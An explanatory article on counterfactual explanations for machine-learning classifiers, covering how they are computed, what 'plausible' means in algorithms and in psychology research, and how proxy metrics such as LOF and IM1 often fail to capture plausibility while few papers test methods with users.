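# Are counterfactual explanations plausible? Definitions, automatic scores and user tests

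## What is a counterfactual explanation and how is one computed?

A bank uses a computer model to score loan applications. One applicant's score is too low, so the bank refuses her a loan. When she asks why, the bank replies, "If you had earned £10,000 more, you would have got it." This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of changes to an input that would have given a different model output. It doesn't describe how the model works internally. Computer scientists have published many algorithms that produce such explanations automatically, and they usually describe the results as plausible. Whether the people who receive the explanations would agree depends a good deal on what the algorithms compute.

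The bank's model is a classifier, a program that takes a list of features describing a case, such as income and debt, and assigns the case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "refuse". It learned its rule from training data, the records of earlier applicants. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. If every possible applicant is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the threshold divides that space in two along the decision boundary. The refused applicant is the query, and a counterfactual is any point on the other side of the boundary. Raising the applicant's income to a million pounds would probably produce one. There are usually countless such points, so the main difficulty is choosing one.

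### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed choosing the nearest. They took the idea from philosophy, where a counterfactual statement is about the "closest possible world" in which something is different. Their computation turns ordinary training around. To train a classifier, one holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until its errors are small. To find a counterfactual, one holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, minimising this loss function:

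$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the query, $x'$ is the candidate counterfactual, $f(x')$ is the model's score for the candidate and $y'$ is the target score. The first term, the prediction term, is large when the candidate's score is far from the target. The second term is the distance between the candidate and the query. The weight $\lambda$ (lambda) balances the two terms.

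Distance needs some care, because a pound of income and a year of employment are not comparable quantities. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature normally varies, and add up the results:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose five earlier applicants earned £22,000, £28,000, £34,000, £40,000 and £70,000. The median is £34,000, and the incomes differ from it by £12,000, £6,000, £0, £6,000 and £36,000. The median of those differences, £6,000, is the MAD. It would still be £6,000 if the top earner had made £700,000, so the MAD suits data with a few extreme values.

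Now take an invented applicant with an income of £26,000, debts of £8,000 and two years in her current job. Let the MAD be £2,000 for debt and two years for time in the job, and let the bank's model be as simple as possible, with approval at 0.5 or above:

score = 0.02 × income in thousands − 0.03 × debt in thousands + 0.04 × years in job − 0.06

Her score is 0.52 − 0.24 + 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.30. An income of £36,000, with everything else unchanged, brings it to exactly 0.50. The distance is 10,000 / 6,000, or about 1.67.

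The weight $\lambda$ controls how close the result gets to the target $y'$, which is 0.5 in this example. With $\lambda$ at 10, changing nothing gives a loss of 10 × 0.2², or 0.4, while reaching the boundary gives a loss of 1.67. The minimum is then the query itself, which explains nothing. With $\lambda$ at 100, the minimum is a raise of about £7,900, and the score is still only 0.46. With $\lambda$ at 1,000, it is a raise of about £9,800, and the score is 0.496. In practice, Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, increasing $\lambda$ each time, until the result is close enough to the target. They also start each search from several random points, since a search can get stuck in a poor local solution.

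The result also depends on the target $y'$. If a programmer sets it to 1 in this example, the search moves toward an income of £61,000, although £36,000 is enough. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020), the paper behind the program DiCE, addresses this problem by replacing the squared term with a hinge loss. This penalty drops to zero once the score clears the threshold by a fixed margin.

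The distance formula adds up absolute differences, which makes it an L1 distance. Minimising an L1 distance tends to leave most features unchanged. In the example, each unit of distance adds 0.12 to the score for income, 0.08 for time in the job and 0.06 for paying off debt, so the shortest distance that gains 0.20 comes from changing income alone. Squaring the scaled differences before adding them penalises one large change more than several small ones, and the minimum becomes a mixture of £5,900 more income, £980 less debt and 1.3 more years in the job.

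Wachter and colleagues saw much the same on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam (LSAT) score. Then they asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With squared distances, the explanations changed the exam score and also slightly adjusted the grade average. With the L1 distance, they left the grade average untouched, and one explanation was just "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". The L1 distance only tends to change fewer features, though. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, point to tests in which many counterfactuals from this kind of search still changed more than four features.

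### Validity, proximity and sparsity

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the other output for it. Raising the applicant's income to £30,000 gives a score of 0.38, so "if you had earned £4,000 more" would be an invalid counterfactual and a false statement about the model. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the query under a stated distance measure. Sparsity is how few features differ between the two. The table applies all three to the applicant's case. Its last column shows an invented earlier customer whose loan the bank approved.

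| | Query | L1 search | Squared-distance search | Approved customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £26,000 | £36,000 | £31,900 | £34,000 |
| Debt | £8,000 | £8,000 | £7,020 | £6,000 |
| Years in job | 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| L1 distance from query | – | 1.67 | 2.13 | 3.33 |
| Features changed | – | 1 | 3 | 3 |

All three alternatives are valid. The one from the L1 search is the closest counterfactual, which from here on means the result of minimising distance to the query, with no other condition on what it looks like.

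Published numbers for these properties need careful reading because researchers compute them differently. The income-only counterfactual, for example, gets a different sparsity score under each of three definitions. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) counts the changed features, which gives 1. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, use the fraction of features changed, which gives 0.33. Mothilal and colleagues subtract that fraction from one so that higher is better, which gives 0.67. Changes in features without a natural scale, such as occupation, are even harder to measure. Mothilal and colleagues count any change in such a feature as a distance of 1, though they concede that getting a new degree is much harder than most other changes. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods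 for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), there are no clear guidelines for using any single measure beyond the check for validity.

### Inventing a case or finding one

The two searches in the table synthesise a counterfactual by changing the query's numbers until the score crosses the threshold. The person this describes may not exist. The other approach, which produced the approved customer in the last column, searches the data for the nearest unlike neighbour, the real case from another class that is closest to the query. The bank would then tell the applicant about a similar customer who did get the loan.

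Keane and Smyth illustrate retrieval with an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. The query is an 80 kg man who has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach and is over the limit. A useful counterfactual is a man of the same weight who drank the same amount over an hour and a half and was under the limit. A poor one is a woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours after a full meal. She was also under the limit, but she differs from the man in four ways, so it is hard to tell which differences mattered.

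Retrieving a real case as the counterfactual avoids impossible values, unless the records are wrong, but the case can be far from the query. In the table, the real customer is twice as far from the query as the closest counterfactual and differs on every feature. When Keane and Smyth compared cases across class boundaries in 20 widely used datasets, pairs that differed in at most two features made up less than 1% of the total in nearly every dataset. They counted any numerical difference as a change, but allowing a 1% tolerance did not help much. As a compromise, their own method takes the pattern of differences from a good pair of real cases and applies it to a new query.

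### Why the approach spread

The most practical reason to use counterfactual explanations is to give advice. Mothilal and colleagues observe that "poor credit history" may be the true reason for a refused loan and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do next. A counterfactual gives her something to aim for. It is also true of the model by construction because it reports an actual output, whereas several rival techniques explain a simplified copy of the model that may behave differently. Wachter and colleagues also wanted counterfactuals to help people understand and contest decisions, without requiring companies to disclose their algorithms.

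Another argument for counterfactual explanations comes from psychology. Keane and Smyth summarise research which found that people spontaneously think about what might have been, and that these thoughts prompt them to look for causes. If people already reason this way about missed trains and lost matches, an explanation in the same form ought to suit them.

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation, but that companies should provide counterfactuals anyway. The EU Court of Justice later considered such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the GDPR does give people in her position a genuine right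 to an explanation. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm would not be enough. However, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

Each of these reasons assumes that the person can understand the explanation. Advice is useless if she cannot imagine following it. The psychological research is about alternatives that people think up themselves, and a counterfactual computed by minimizing a loss function may look nothing like those. The legal argument explicitly requires the explanation to be intelligible.

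### Valid, close and absurd

The loss function does not ensure that the result makes sense, so someone has to spot implausible values and correct for them. The law school data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black. With plain squared distances, Wachter and colleagues got counterfactuals in which a student's race was 0.3, 0.9 or −1.0. When they forced the value to be 0 or 1, they got grade averages of −1.6, 5.3 and 8.4 on a scale that normally ends at 4. Scaling the distance brought the grades back into range. Even the L1 distance still gave race values of 0.1 and 0.2 when they did not force a whole number.

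Limits on single features do not rule out absurd combinations of values. The search treats features as independent, so it can suggest that someone get a higher degree and become younger, an example given by Mothilal and colleagues. Wachter and colleagues defended treating features as independent, arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that a person checking her file for errors does not need one. Their argument seems fair for checking a file but less convincing for advice about the future.

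Wachter and colleagues noted that the same kind of search, run on an image classifier, produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a picture that people barely see but that flip the model's answer. The altered pictures seem to lie just outside the range of real images. They concluded that coming from a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original input. A recent benchmark by Furman and colleagues partly supports this. Among methods that explain single classifications, Wachter and colleagues' search was one of two that gave closer counterfactuals, which may fall where training data are sparse. On tasks where the model predicts a quantity, the search stayed nearer to the data than the one other method tested, so close counterfactuals are not always implausible.

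A counterfactual can be valid, close to the query and sparse, yet still describe something impossible, even if it changes only one feature. Suppose a model sorts houses into a cheaper and a more expensive class, and it puts a house with two rooms in the cheaper one. The search returns the same house with 2.312 rooms. This counterfactual is valid because the model puts it in the more expensive class. Its proximity and sparsity are excellent because it adds less than a third of a room and changes nothing else. But a house can't have 2.312 rooms. Cases like this led researchers to make plausibility a separate requirement, though they didn't all mean the same thing by the word.

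## What does it mean to call a counterfactual plausible?

In everyday speech, a plausible story is one that could well be true. A counterfactual that describes a house with 2.312 rooms isn't plausible. Inventors of counterfactual methods usually promise plausibility in roughly this everyday sense. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) sum up the promise in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* as counterfactuals that people would find realistic, understandable and suitable as explanations. A computer can't directly optimise for what people would find realistic, so each inventor needs a computable substitute.

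Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, distinguish computational plausibility from psychological plausibility. A counterfactual is computationally plausible if it meets a formal definition, such as lying in a dense region of the training data, and psychologically plausible if people judge it to be so.

### What the algorithms compute

The oldest substitute is closeness to the query. The reasoning is that a small change is easy to take in, and a world that differs from the real one in a single small respect is easy to believe in. Wachter and colleagues' search is the standard example. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the preference for minimum distance to the philosopher David Lewis. They also compare distance measures. Counting the changed features,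 for instance, gives sparse counterfactuals, but the count is hard to minimise because it has no slope for a search to follow.

Other researchers focus less on how far a feature moves than on which features change. They consider a counterfactual plausible if it changes only features that can change at all, that the person can do something about, or whose change makes causal sense. *Capturing Users' Reality* (Förster, Hühn and colleagues, 2021) reviews some methods in which experts set the permitted features and ranges before the search starts, and others in which a filter removes unsuitable results afterwards. Such rules can still allow absurd combinations, such as Förster and colleagues' example of a teenage loan applicant who has held a full-time job for ten years.

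Causal sense is even harder to define formally. According to Chou and colleagues, the major algorithms are not based on a causal theory and so report spurious correlations. Suppose that, in the bank's records, people who repaid their loans also tended to have a landline. "If you had a landline, you would have got the loan" could then be true of the model but still seem absurd to the applicant.

A third approach is to keep the counterfactual within the data distribution, since a case that resembles many real cases is probably a possible one. Kuhl and colleagues write this as the usual search with one extra condition:

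$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\ell(f(x'),y')+C\cdot\theta(x',x)\quad\text{subject to }x'\in\mathcal{P}$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction term, $\theta$ is the distance term and $C$ is the weight between them. The new part is $\mathcal{P}$, the set of all plausible cases, but the formula does not define which cases are plausible.

One option is to accept only counterfactuals in regions where the training data are dense. Förster and colleagues penalise unlikely counterfactuals instead of excluding them. They estimate from a sample of real cases how likely each combination of values is, and their search then minimises a weighted sum of the penalty for being unlikely and a penalty for being far from the query. They also describe a method by Poyiadzi and colleagues that links the training cases into a network and looks for a realistic route from the query to the counterfactual.

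For images, Delaney and colleagues describe methods that use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an input into a short code and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on real pictures tends to rebuild strange ones badly, so a method called CEM-PN adds the rebuilding error to its loss. Another method, Revise, searches among the codes and turns each candidate back into a picture. These candidates look more like the training data, but a small change in the code can alter many pixels, so the result may be neither sparse nor close to the query.

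The strictest version of $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the training cases. Kuhl and colleagues used this version in their experiment, and retrieving a nearest unlike neighbour also assumes that whatever has happened can happen. Keane and Smyth's method, which adapts a pair of real cases to a new query, relaxes this restriction slightly. But as Förster and colleagues point out, a real case need not be typical. If the bank's records include a 19-year-old lottery winner, a counterfactual based on him would be far-fetched even though his case is real.

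The last substitute is resemblance to a prototype, an example typical of the other class. It answers a complaint about closeness. A counterfactual just across the decision boundary is a borderline case by design, and a handwritten 4 that has barely become a 9 in the model's eyes may still look like a 4 to everyone else. Delaney and colleagues describe a method called VLK that minimises this sum:

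$$\text{loss}=c\,L_{\text{pred}}+\beta L_1+L_2+L_{\text{AE}}+L_{\text{proto}}$$

The term $L_{\text{pred}}$ pushes the prediction toward the other class, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are distances from the query, $L_{\text{AE}}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and $L_{\text{proto}}$ is the distance from the prototype. VLK's prototype is the average encoding of the five nearest cases in the other class, so it is typical of one neighbourhood and not necessarily of the whole class. The loss combines three ideas of plausibility that can conflict, since moving the counterfactual toward the prototype usually moves it away from the query.

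### What people seem to go by

Lewis's theory is about when counterfactual statements are true. *Scientific counterfactuals as make-believe* illustrates it with the sentence "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." The sentence is true if the match lights in all the closest possible worlds where the speaker strikes it. If the real room has oxygen and the match is dry, worlds with no oxygen or a wet match are too remote to count.

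Lewis compared whole worlds, which is different from minimising a distance between two rows of data. A house with 2.312 rooms is numerically close to one with 2, but a world where people buy houses with a third of a room is very different from ours. Lewis's account also has critics among philosophers. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, sees structural problems with both "most" and "similar" in the phrase "most similar".

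Psychologists have asked instead what makes a counterfactual seem plausible. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people go by how easily they can imagine it. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017), in *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, describe the best-known experiment. Two men get to the airport too late for their flights. One misses his by 30 minutes, and the other misses his by only five because it left late. Participants thought the second man would feel more regret, which Kahneman and Tversky explained by proposing that it is easier to imagine him catching his plane. However, participants judged regret rather than plausibility, which appears only in the explanation of their judgments.

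Stanley and colleagues measured plausibility directly. Their participants wrote down 34 events from the past five years of their lives, half good and half bad, such as tripping over a backpack on the way into a chemistry class. A week later, they had 12.5 seconds to imagine each event going better or worse, for example by jumping over the backpack. The next day they imagined the same alternatives again and rated them from 1 to 7 for plausibility, similarity to the real event and ease of imagining, among other things.

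Among the 44 people in the analysis, the alternatives that seemed more similar to the real event also seemed more plausible. The correlation was 0.41 for better alternatives and 0.42 for worse ones. Ease of imagining correlated less strongly with plausibility, at 0.22 and 0.15. Similarity was the best predictor in this study but not a very good one, since all the ratings together explained less than a quarter of the variation in plausibility.

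A correlation doesn't show which judgement influences the other. *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility* (De Brigard, Henne and Stanley, 2021) reports seven studies with 6,405 people that come closer to showing this. When people paid attention to the differences between an imagined world and the real one, they saw the two as less similar and tended to find the counterfactual less plausible. Paying attention to what was identical had the opposite effect. Counterfactual explanations usually mention only the differences, which could make them seem less plausible, although these studies were not about explanations of a model.

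Newer work gives less support to the idea that counterfactuals are plausible because they are easy to imagine. In three experiments, Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026, *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty*) found that people come up with their most plausible and vivid alternatives first. Later alternatives were less plausible but did not feel harder to imagine. Plausibility and difficulty were related in the first experiment, so ease may still be a sign of plausibility even if it isn't the cause.

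Similarity to what happened can't be the whole story either. A bottle that falls off a shelf and melts differs by one word from a bottle that falls off a shelf and smashes. Connell and Keane (2004), in *What plausibly affects plausibility?*, asked 40 students to rate pairs of sentences like these from 0 to 10. The first sentence stayed the same and the second varied:

| Second sentence | Link to "The bottle fell off the shelf" | Average rating for this type of link |
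|---|---|---|
| The bottle smashed | consequence | 7.8 |
| The bottle was pretty | property of the object | 5.5 |
| The bottle sparkled | something that could happen anyway | 4.2 |
| The bottle melted | no obvious link | 2.0 |

The researchers had matched the four types for how often their words occur in similar contexts. In a second experiment, they changed the wording but kept the meaning (hounds "growled" in one version and "snarled" in another) and found no reliable effect. The ratings seem to depend on whether readers can connect the two events using what they already know, rather than on how familiar the combination of words is.

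Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, turned this into a theory. A scenario is plausible if several separate pieces of prior knowledge support it, the explanation is not convoluted, and it doesn't rely on things that nobody has mentioned. Their program searches a store of everyday facts for chains that link two events, then rates the scenario by the number of chains, their length and how many work without assuming something unmentioned. For a waitress who drops a cup that smashes, it finds 11 chains and gives a rating of 8.7, while people gave 9.8. If the cup floats, it finds no chains and gives 0, while people gave 2.0. Across 60 sentence pairs, its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.78. The agreement is impressive, but the test used the same kind of simple sentences that had inspired the theory, and none of them was a counterfactual.

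Prior knowledge also seems to affect what people think is possible. In *Possibility Judgments May Depend on Assessments of Similarity to Known Events*, Goulding and Friedman used 80 events ranging from ordinary to impossible. Average ratings of whether an event was possible correlated strongly with ratings of its similarity to events that people knew had happened.

*Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of how closeness and prior knowledge combine. John's drive to work usually takes between 20 and 30 minutes, but today it took 40. If it had taken less than 40, how long would it have taken? The answer closest to what happened is 39 minutes, and a typical one is 25, but people seem to prefer something in between, such as 33.

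In one experiment, participants learned about a fictional animal that eats between one and ten berries a day, and saw records for 40 days. One group learned that an enzyme in the animal's blood makes it eat either very little or a lot. They then read that the animal had eaten one berry, and rated how plausible other amounts would have been if it had eaten more. Their ratings leaned toward both extremes, whereas a simple preference for nearby numbers would have favored two and three over nine and ten. They had apparently inferred that the enzyme was present and kept it in the world they imagined. The pattern was weak or absent in two comparison groups, who had learned that the enzyme was a result of the eating or had nothing to do with it. The analysis covered 207 people, all of whom had shown that they had learned the records reasonably well. For them at least, how close an imagined world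 seemed to the real one depended on what they thought had caused the real outcome, which a distance formula with no causal model would miss.

Förster and colleagues' definition of coherence, which they draw from social science, includes both closeness and prior knowledge. The scenario has to be realistic, and its contrast with the facts has to suit the case. An explanation that changes everything about an applicant fails the second requirement if a slightly higher income would have been enough.

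### Plausible, feasible or actionable?

Papers on counterfactuals often don't distinguish between "plausible", "feasible" and "actionable". A counterfactual is plausible if the situation it describes is believable. It is feasible if there is a way to reach that situation from the query, and actionable if the person receiving the explanation can bring it about. Förster and colleagues count feasibility as part of coherence but treat actionability as an extra property that only some applications need.

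Changes in age show the difference. If a bank tells a man of 50 "If you had been 30, you would have got the loan", it describes a realistic applicant, but one he can never become. A woman of 20 who is told "If you had been 40" will eventually reach that age, but she can't do anything about it now. The landline is the reverse case, because she could order one tomorrow but would still find the explanation absurd.

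An explanation may also be useful even if nobody can act on it. The young woman learns from the counterfactual about age that her youth counts against her in the bank's model, which she might want to challenge.

People may not keep the three properties so separate. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* notes that when people imagine how things might have gone differently, they often change what was most under their control and rarely change natural or social laws. An applicant might therefore find a counterfactual that changes her age odd, even though 40-year-olds are common.

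### One applicant, four counterfactuals

An invented example shows how much the computed meanings can differ. In it, the applicant from the previous section is 20 years old. She earns £26,000, owes £8,000 and has spent two years in her job. The bank's model now also adds 0.01 to the score for each year of age above 20, so her score is still 0.30 and she still needs 0.50. The MAD for age is ten years. The typical approved customer is 42, earns £30,000, owes £7,000 and has spent four years in the job. The bank lists income, debt and time in the job as features an applicant can change.

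The past customer in the last column is the nearest approved customer of exactly her age. "Similar applicants" are those in the bank's records within a distance of 0.5. The counts are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Higher pay | Longer service | Greater age | Past customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What differs from the query | income £36,000 | 7 years in job | age 40 | income £34,000, debt £6,000, 4 years in job |
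| Score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Distance from query | 1.67 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Changes only listed features | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Similar applicants | 6 | 0 | 90 | 2 |
| Real case | no | no | no | yes |
| Distance from typical approved customer | 4.70 | 4.87 | 2.37 | 3.37 |

Of the four counterfactuals, higher pay is closest to the query. Greater age has the most similar applicants and most resembles the typical customer, but it is the only one that breaks the bank's rule about features. A method that returns only real cases must return the past customer, who is farthest from the query. Longer service satisfies the rule, but it would mean that she started her job at 13.

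On the psychological accounts, whether a counterfactual is plausible depends on what the person judging it knows. Almost anyone would reject longer service, knowing that 13-year-olds don't have permanent jobs. Higher pay fits what the applicant knows if she has friends her age who earn £36,000 on building sites, but it may seem absurd to her if everyone she knows earns the minimum wage. In either case, a loan officer who has seen thousands of applications might disagree with her.

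Someone who calls a counterfactual plausible is therefore making a claim about what a particular audience knows, and a computed definition of plausibility is a hypothesis about that audience. A density estimate, for example, will match the applicant's judgement only if the people she knows about resemble the people in the bank's records, so it could match the loan officer's judgement but not hers. According to Delaney and colleagues, most claims that a method produces plausible counterfactuals rest on intuition rather than psychological evidence.

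## How do researchers support plausibility claims without asking people?

Papers that introduce a counterfactual method usually support it with a table of computed scores, often including one for plausibility. The plausibility score is a proxy metric, used in place of people's judgements. Common proxy metrics for plausibility measure how much a counterfactual resembles the training data, though they define resemblance in different ways.

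### Measuring resemblance to the data

One way is to fit a probability model to the training data and look up how likely the model makes the counterfactual. Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, define plausibility like this for systems that recommend films, books or shops. Their example is a viewer who gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars and wants to know why the system recommended *Kill Bill*. An explanation that lowers the rating to three stars counts as more plausible than one that lowers it to a single star, because someone with this viewer's other ratings is more likely to give three. In its simplest form, the kind of model they use (a sum-product network) looks like this:

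$$p(x)=\sum_{m} w_m\prod_{j}p_{mj}(x_j)$$

The model treats the data as a mixture of groups. The weight $w_m$ is the share of the data in group $m$, and $p_{mj}(x_j)$ is how common the value $x_j$ is for feature $j$ within that group. Multiplying many small probabilities gives tiny numbers, so researchers report the logarithm. A higher log-likelihood means a more plausible counterfactual.

The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) needs no probability model. It compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around the point's neighbours:

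$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}(z)}{\mathrm{lrd}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{lrd}(x)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\max\{d_k(z),\,d(x,z)\}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ real cases nearest to $x$, and $d_k(z)$ is the distance from $z$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The local reachability density, lrd, is high when the neighbours are close. A LOF near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a LOF well above 1 means it is isolated.

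Suppose a town's records contain 16 houses, one for each combination of one to four rooms and 60, 70, 80 or 90 square metres. One room or ten square metres counts as one unit of distance, and $k$ is exactly two neighbours. Each house then has two neighbours one unit away, so each has a density of 1 and a LOF of 1. The table adds two houses that are not in the records.

| | 2.312 rooms, 70 m² | One-room loft, 120 m² |
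|---|---|---|
| Distances to the two nearest houses | 0.312 and 0.688 | 3 and 4 |
| Distances after applying the maximum | 1 and 1 | 3 and 4 |
| Density | 1 | 0.29 |
| LOF | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Could it exist? | no | yes |

The impossible house gets the same score as every real one, while the loft, which someone could easily build, looks like an outlier. A poorly chosen likelihood model does slightly worse. If a programmer fits a bell curve to the room counts, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, a house with 2.312 rooms comes out about 9% more likely than one with 2, because it is nearer the average. A model that allows only whole numbers of rooms would give it a probability of zero, but that model relies on the programmer knowing that room counts are whole numbers, and somebody has to supply such knowledge for every feature.

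Likelihood and LOF also depend only on the counterfactual and the training data, not on the query. A counterfactual describing a 42-year-old with an average income and average debts gets the same excellent score whether the bank is explaining its decision to a student or to a pensioner.

### Rebuilding the counterfactual

The third common score is an autoencoder's squared reconstruction error, $\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2$, which is usually larger for unusual inputs. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, noted that this score can miss counterfactuals that are unusual only for their new class. For example, adding bedrooms to a house without adding floor space might raise a model's valuation from under £500,000 to over it. The altered house would be unusual among houses worth more than £500,000, which are mostly bigger,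 but an autoencoder trained on all houses could miss this because the house isn't especially unusual among houses in general.

They therefore trained a separate autoencoder for each class and compared the errors in a score called IM1:

$$\mathrm{IM1}(x')=\frac{\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}_{\text{target}}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}_{\text{original}}(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. An IM1 below 1 means that the autoencoder for the new class rebuilds the counterfactual better than the autoencoder for the old class. In one example, a search altered a handwritten 5 so that the classifier labelled it a 3, but it still looked like a 5. This counterfactual had an IM1 of 1.81. A second counterfactual, a recognisable 6, had an IM1 of 1.04.

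Lower is better, but 1.04 is still above 1, so even the good example was very slightly easier to rebuild as a 5. Van Looveren and Klaise tried six versions of their search on handwritten digits, and the average IM1 was above 1 for all of them, ranging from 1.56 for the simplest version to 1.10 for the best. The score ranks the versions in a sensible order, but its natural cutoff of 1 doesn't separate the pictures that look right from the ones that don't.

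Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested the scores themselves by comparing three methods whose pictures differed visibly in quality and checking whether the scores matched the visible differences. On handwritten digits, IM1 did well on average but could mislead in single cases. Two counterfactuals for the same 1, a 7 and a 0, looked equally realistic to them, yet the 7 scored twice as well. On photographs of faces, the three methods' IM1 scores barely differed (0.98, 0.99 and 1.03), and the method with the most realistic faces scored worst.

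A companion score, IM2, compares the image rebuilt by the new class's autoencoder with the one rebuilt by an autoencoder for all classes. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that an almost completely black image scored better on IM2 than a readable 8, presumably because an empty image is easy to rebuild. Rescaling the pixels from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] also changed one method's average IM2 more than eightfold, although the counterfactuals were the same. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) omits IM2 because junk data scored much the same as real data. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists both scores as plausibility metrics, but warns that autoencoders can be sensitive to small perturbations.

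Hvilshøj and colleagues tested automatic scores without involving anyone outside the research team. They judged by eye which pictures were good, and left user studies out of their comparison because such studies are usually specific to one domain.

### How many papers asked anyone?

In a 2021 paper, Mark Keane, Eoin Kenny, Eoin Delaney and Barry Smyth surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and recorded how often researchers had tested them and on whom.

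| What the researchers did | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran any user study on counterfactual explanations | 36 of 117 papers | 31% |
| Tested a specific method with users | 25 papers | 21% of 117, or 25% of 100 |
| Compared two or more methods with users | 7 of 100 method papers | 7% |
| Made any comparison, with or without users | 40 of 100 method papers | 40% |

The audit gives both 21% and "25 out of 100" for tests of a specific method. Since 25 is 21% of 117, these are probably the same papers divided by different totals. The 40% is a generous count because it includes papers that compared a method only with variants of itself. Many of the user studies had few participants or poor statistics, and many compared counterfactuals with no explanation, which provides little evidence about whether one algorithm's output is more plausible than another's.

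Later papers have often misreported these figures. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) reports that researchers had directly tested about 7% of methods with users, but this is the share with a comparative user test. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that 21% of papers had any user testing, while the audit's figure is 31%. Delaney and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on misclassified images, get the percentages right but write 127 papers instead of 117. The audit's wording makes some of this confusion easy, since at one point it describes the 7% as studies of the "detailed properties" of methods, without mentioning comparison.

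The audit is now five years old, but *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still cites its figures of 21% and 7% as the state of the field. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) published a newer count, covering explanations of every kind, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study.

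The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss any user study that the title and abstract don't mention. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had evaluated with users. But even if their search missed nine out of ten studies, the share would only be 7%. The studies they found also varied a lot in quality. Thirteen of the 128 gave no number of participants, and many amounted to asking people whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no.

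### Going round in a circle

Using a score in place of people would be harmless if the score were an independent check. Often it isn't, because the inventors have already built it into the method. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. The inventors assume that people find a counterfactual plausible if it resembles the training data.
2. They design a search that penalises or rejects counterfactuals that don't resemble the training data.
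3. They measure how much the search's results resemble the training data.
4. The results score well, usually better than those of a search without the penalty.
5. The inventors conclude that their method produces plausible counterfactuals.

A search designed to stay near the data will nearly always score well on closeness to the data, so a good score mainly confirms that the search works. The conclusion that its counterfactuals are plausible depends on the assumption that counterfactuals near the data are plausible, which the procedure doesn't test. If people found these counterfactuals baffling, the scores would be the same. By the same reasoning, a researcher could define a plausible income as a round number, write a search that rounds every income to the nearest £1,000, and score higher on roundness than every competing method. Keane and his co-auditors point out the circularity in a footnote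 but don't pursue it.

*ACE* (2025) gives an infinite penalty to any candidate that LOF classes as an outlier during its search, and no penalty to the rest. Running the same LOF test on the results would be pointless because the search has already rejected every candidate that fails it.

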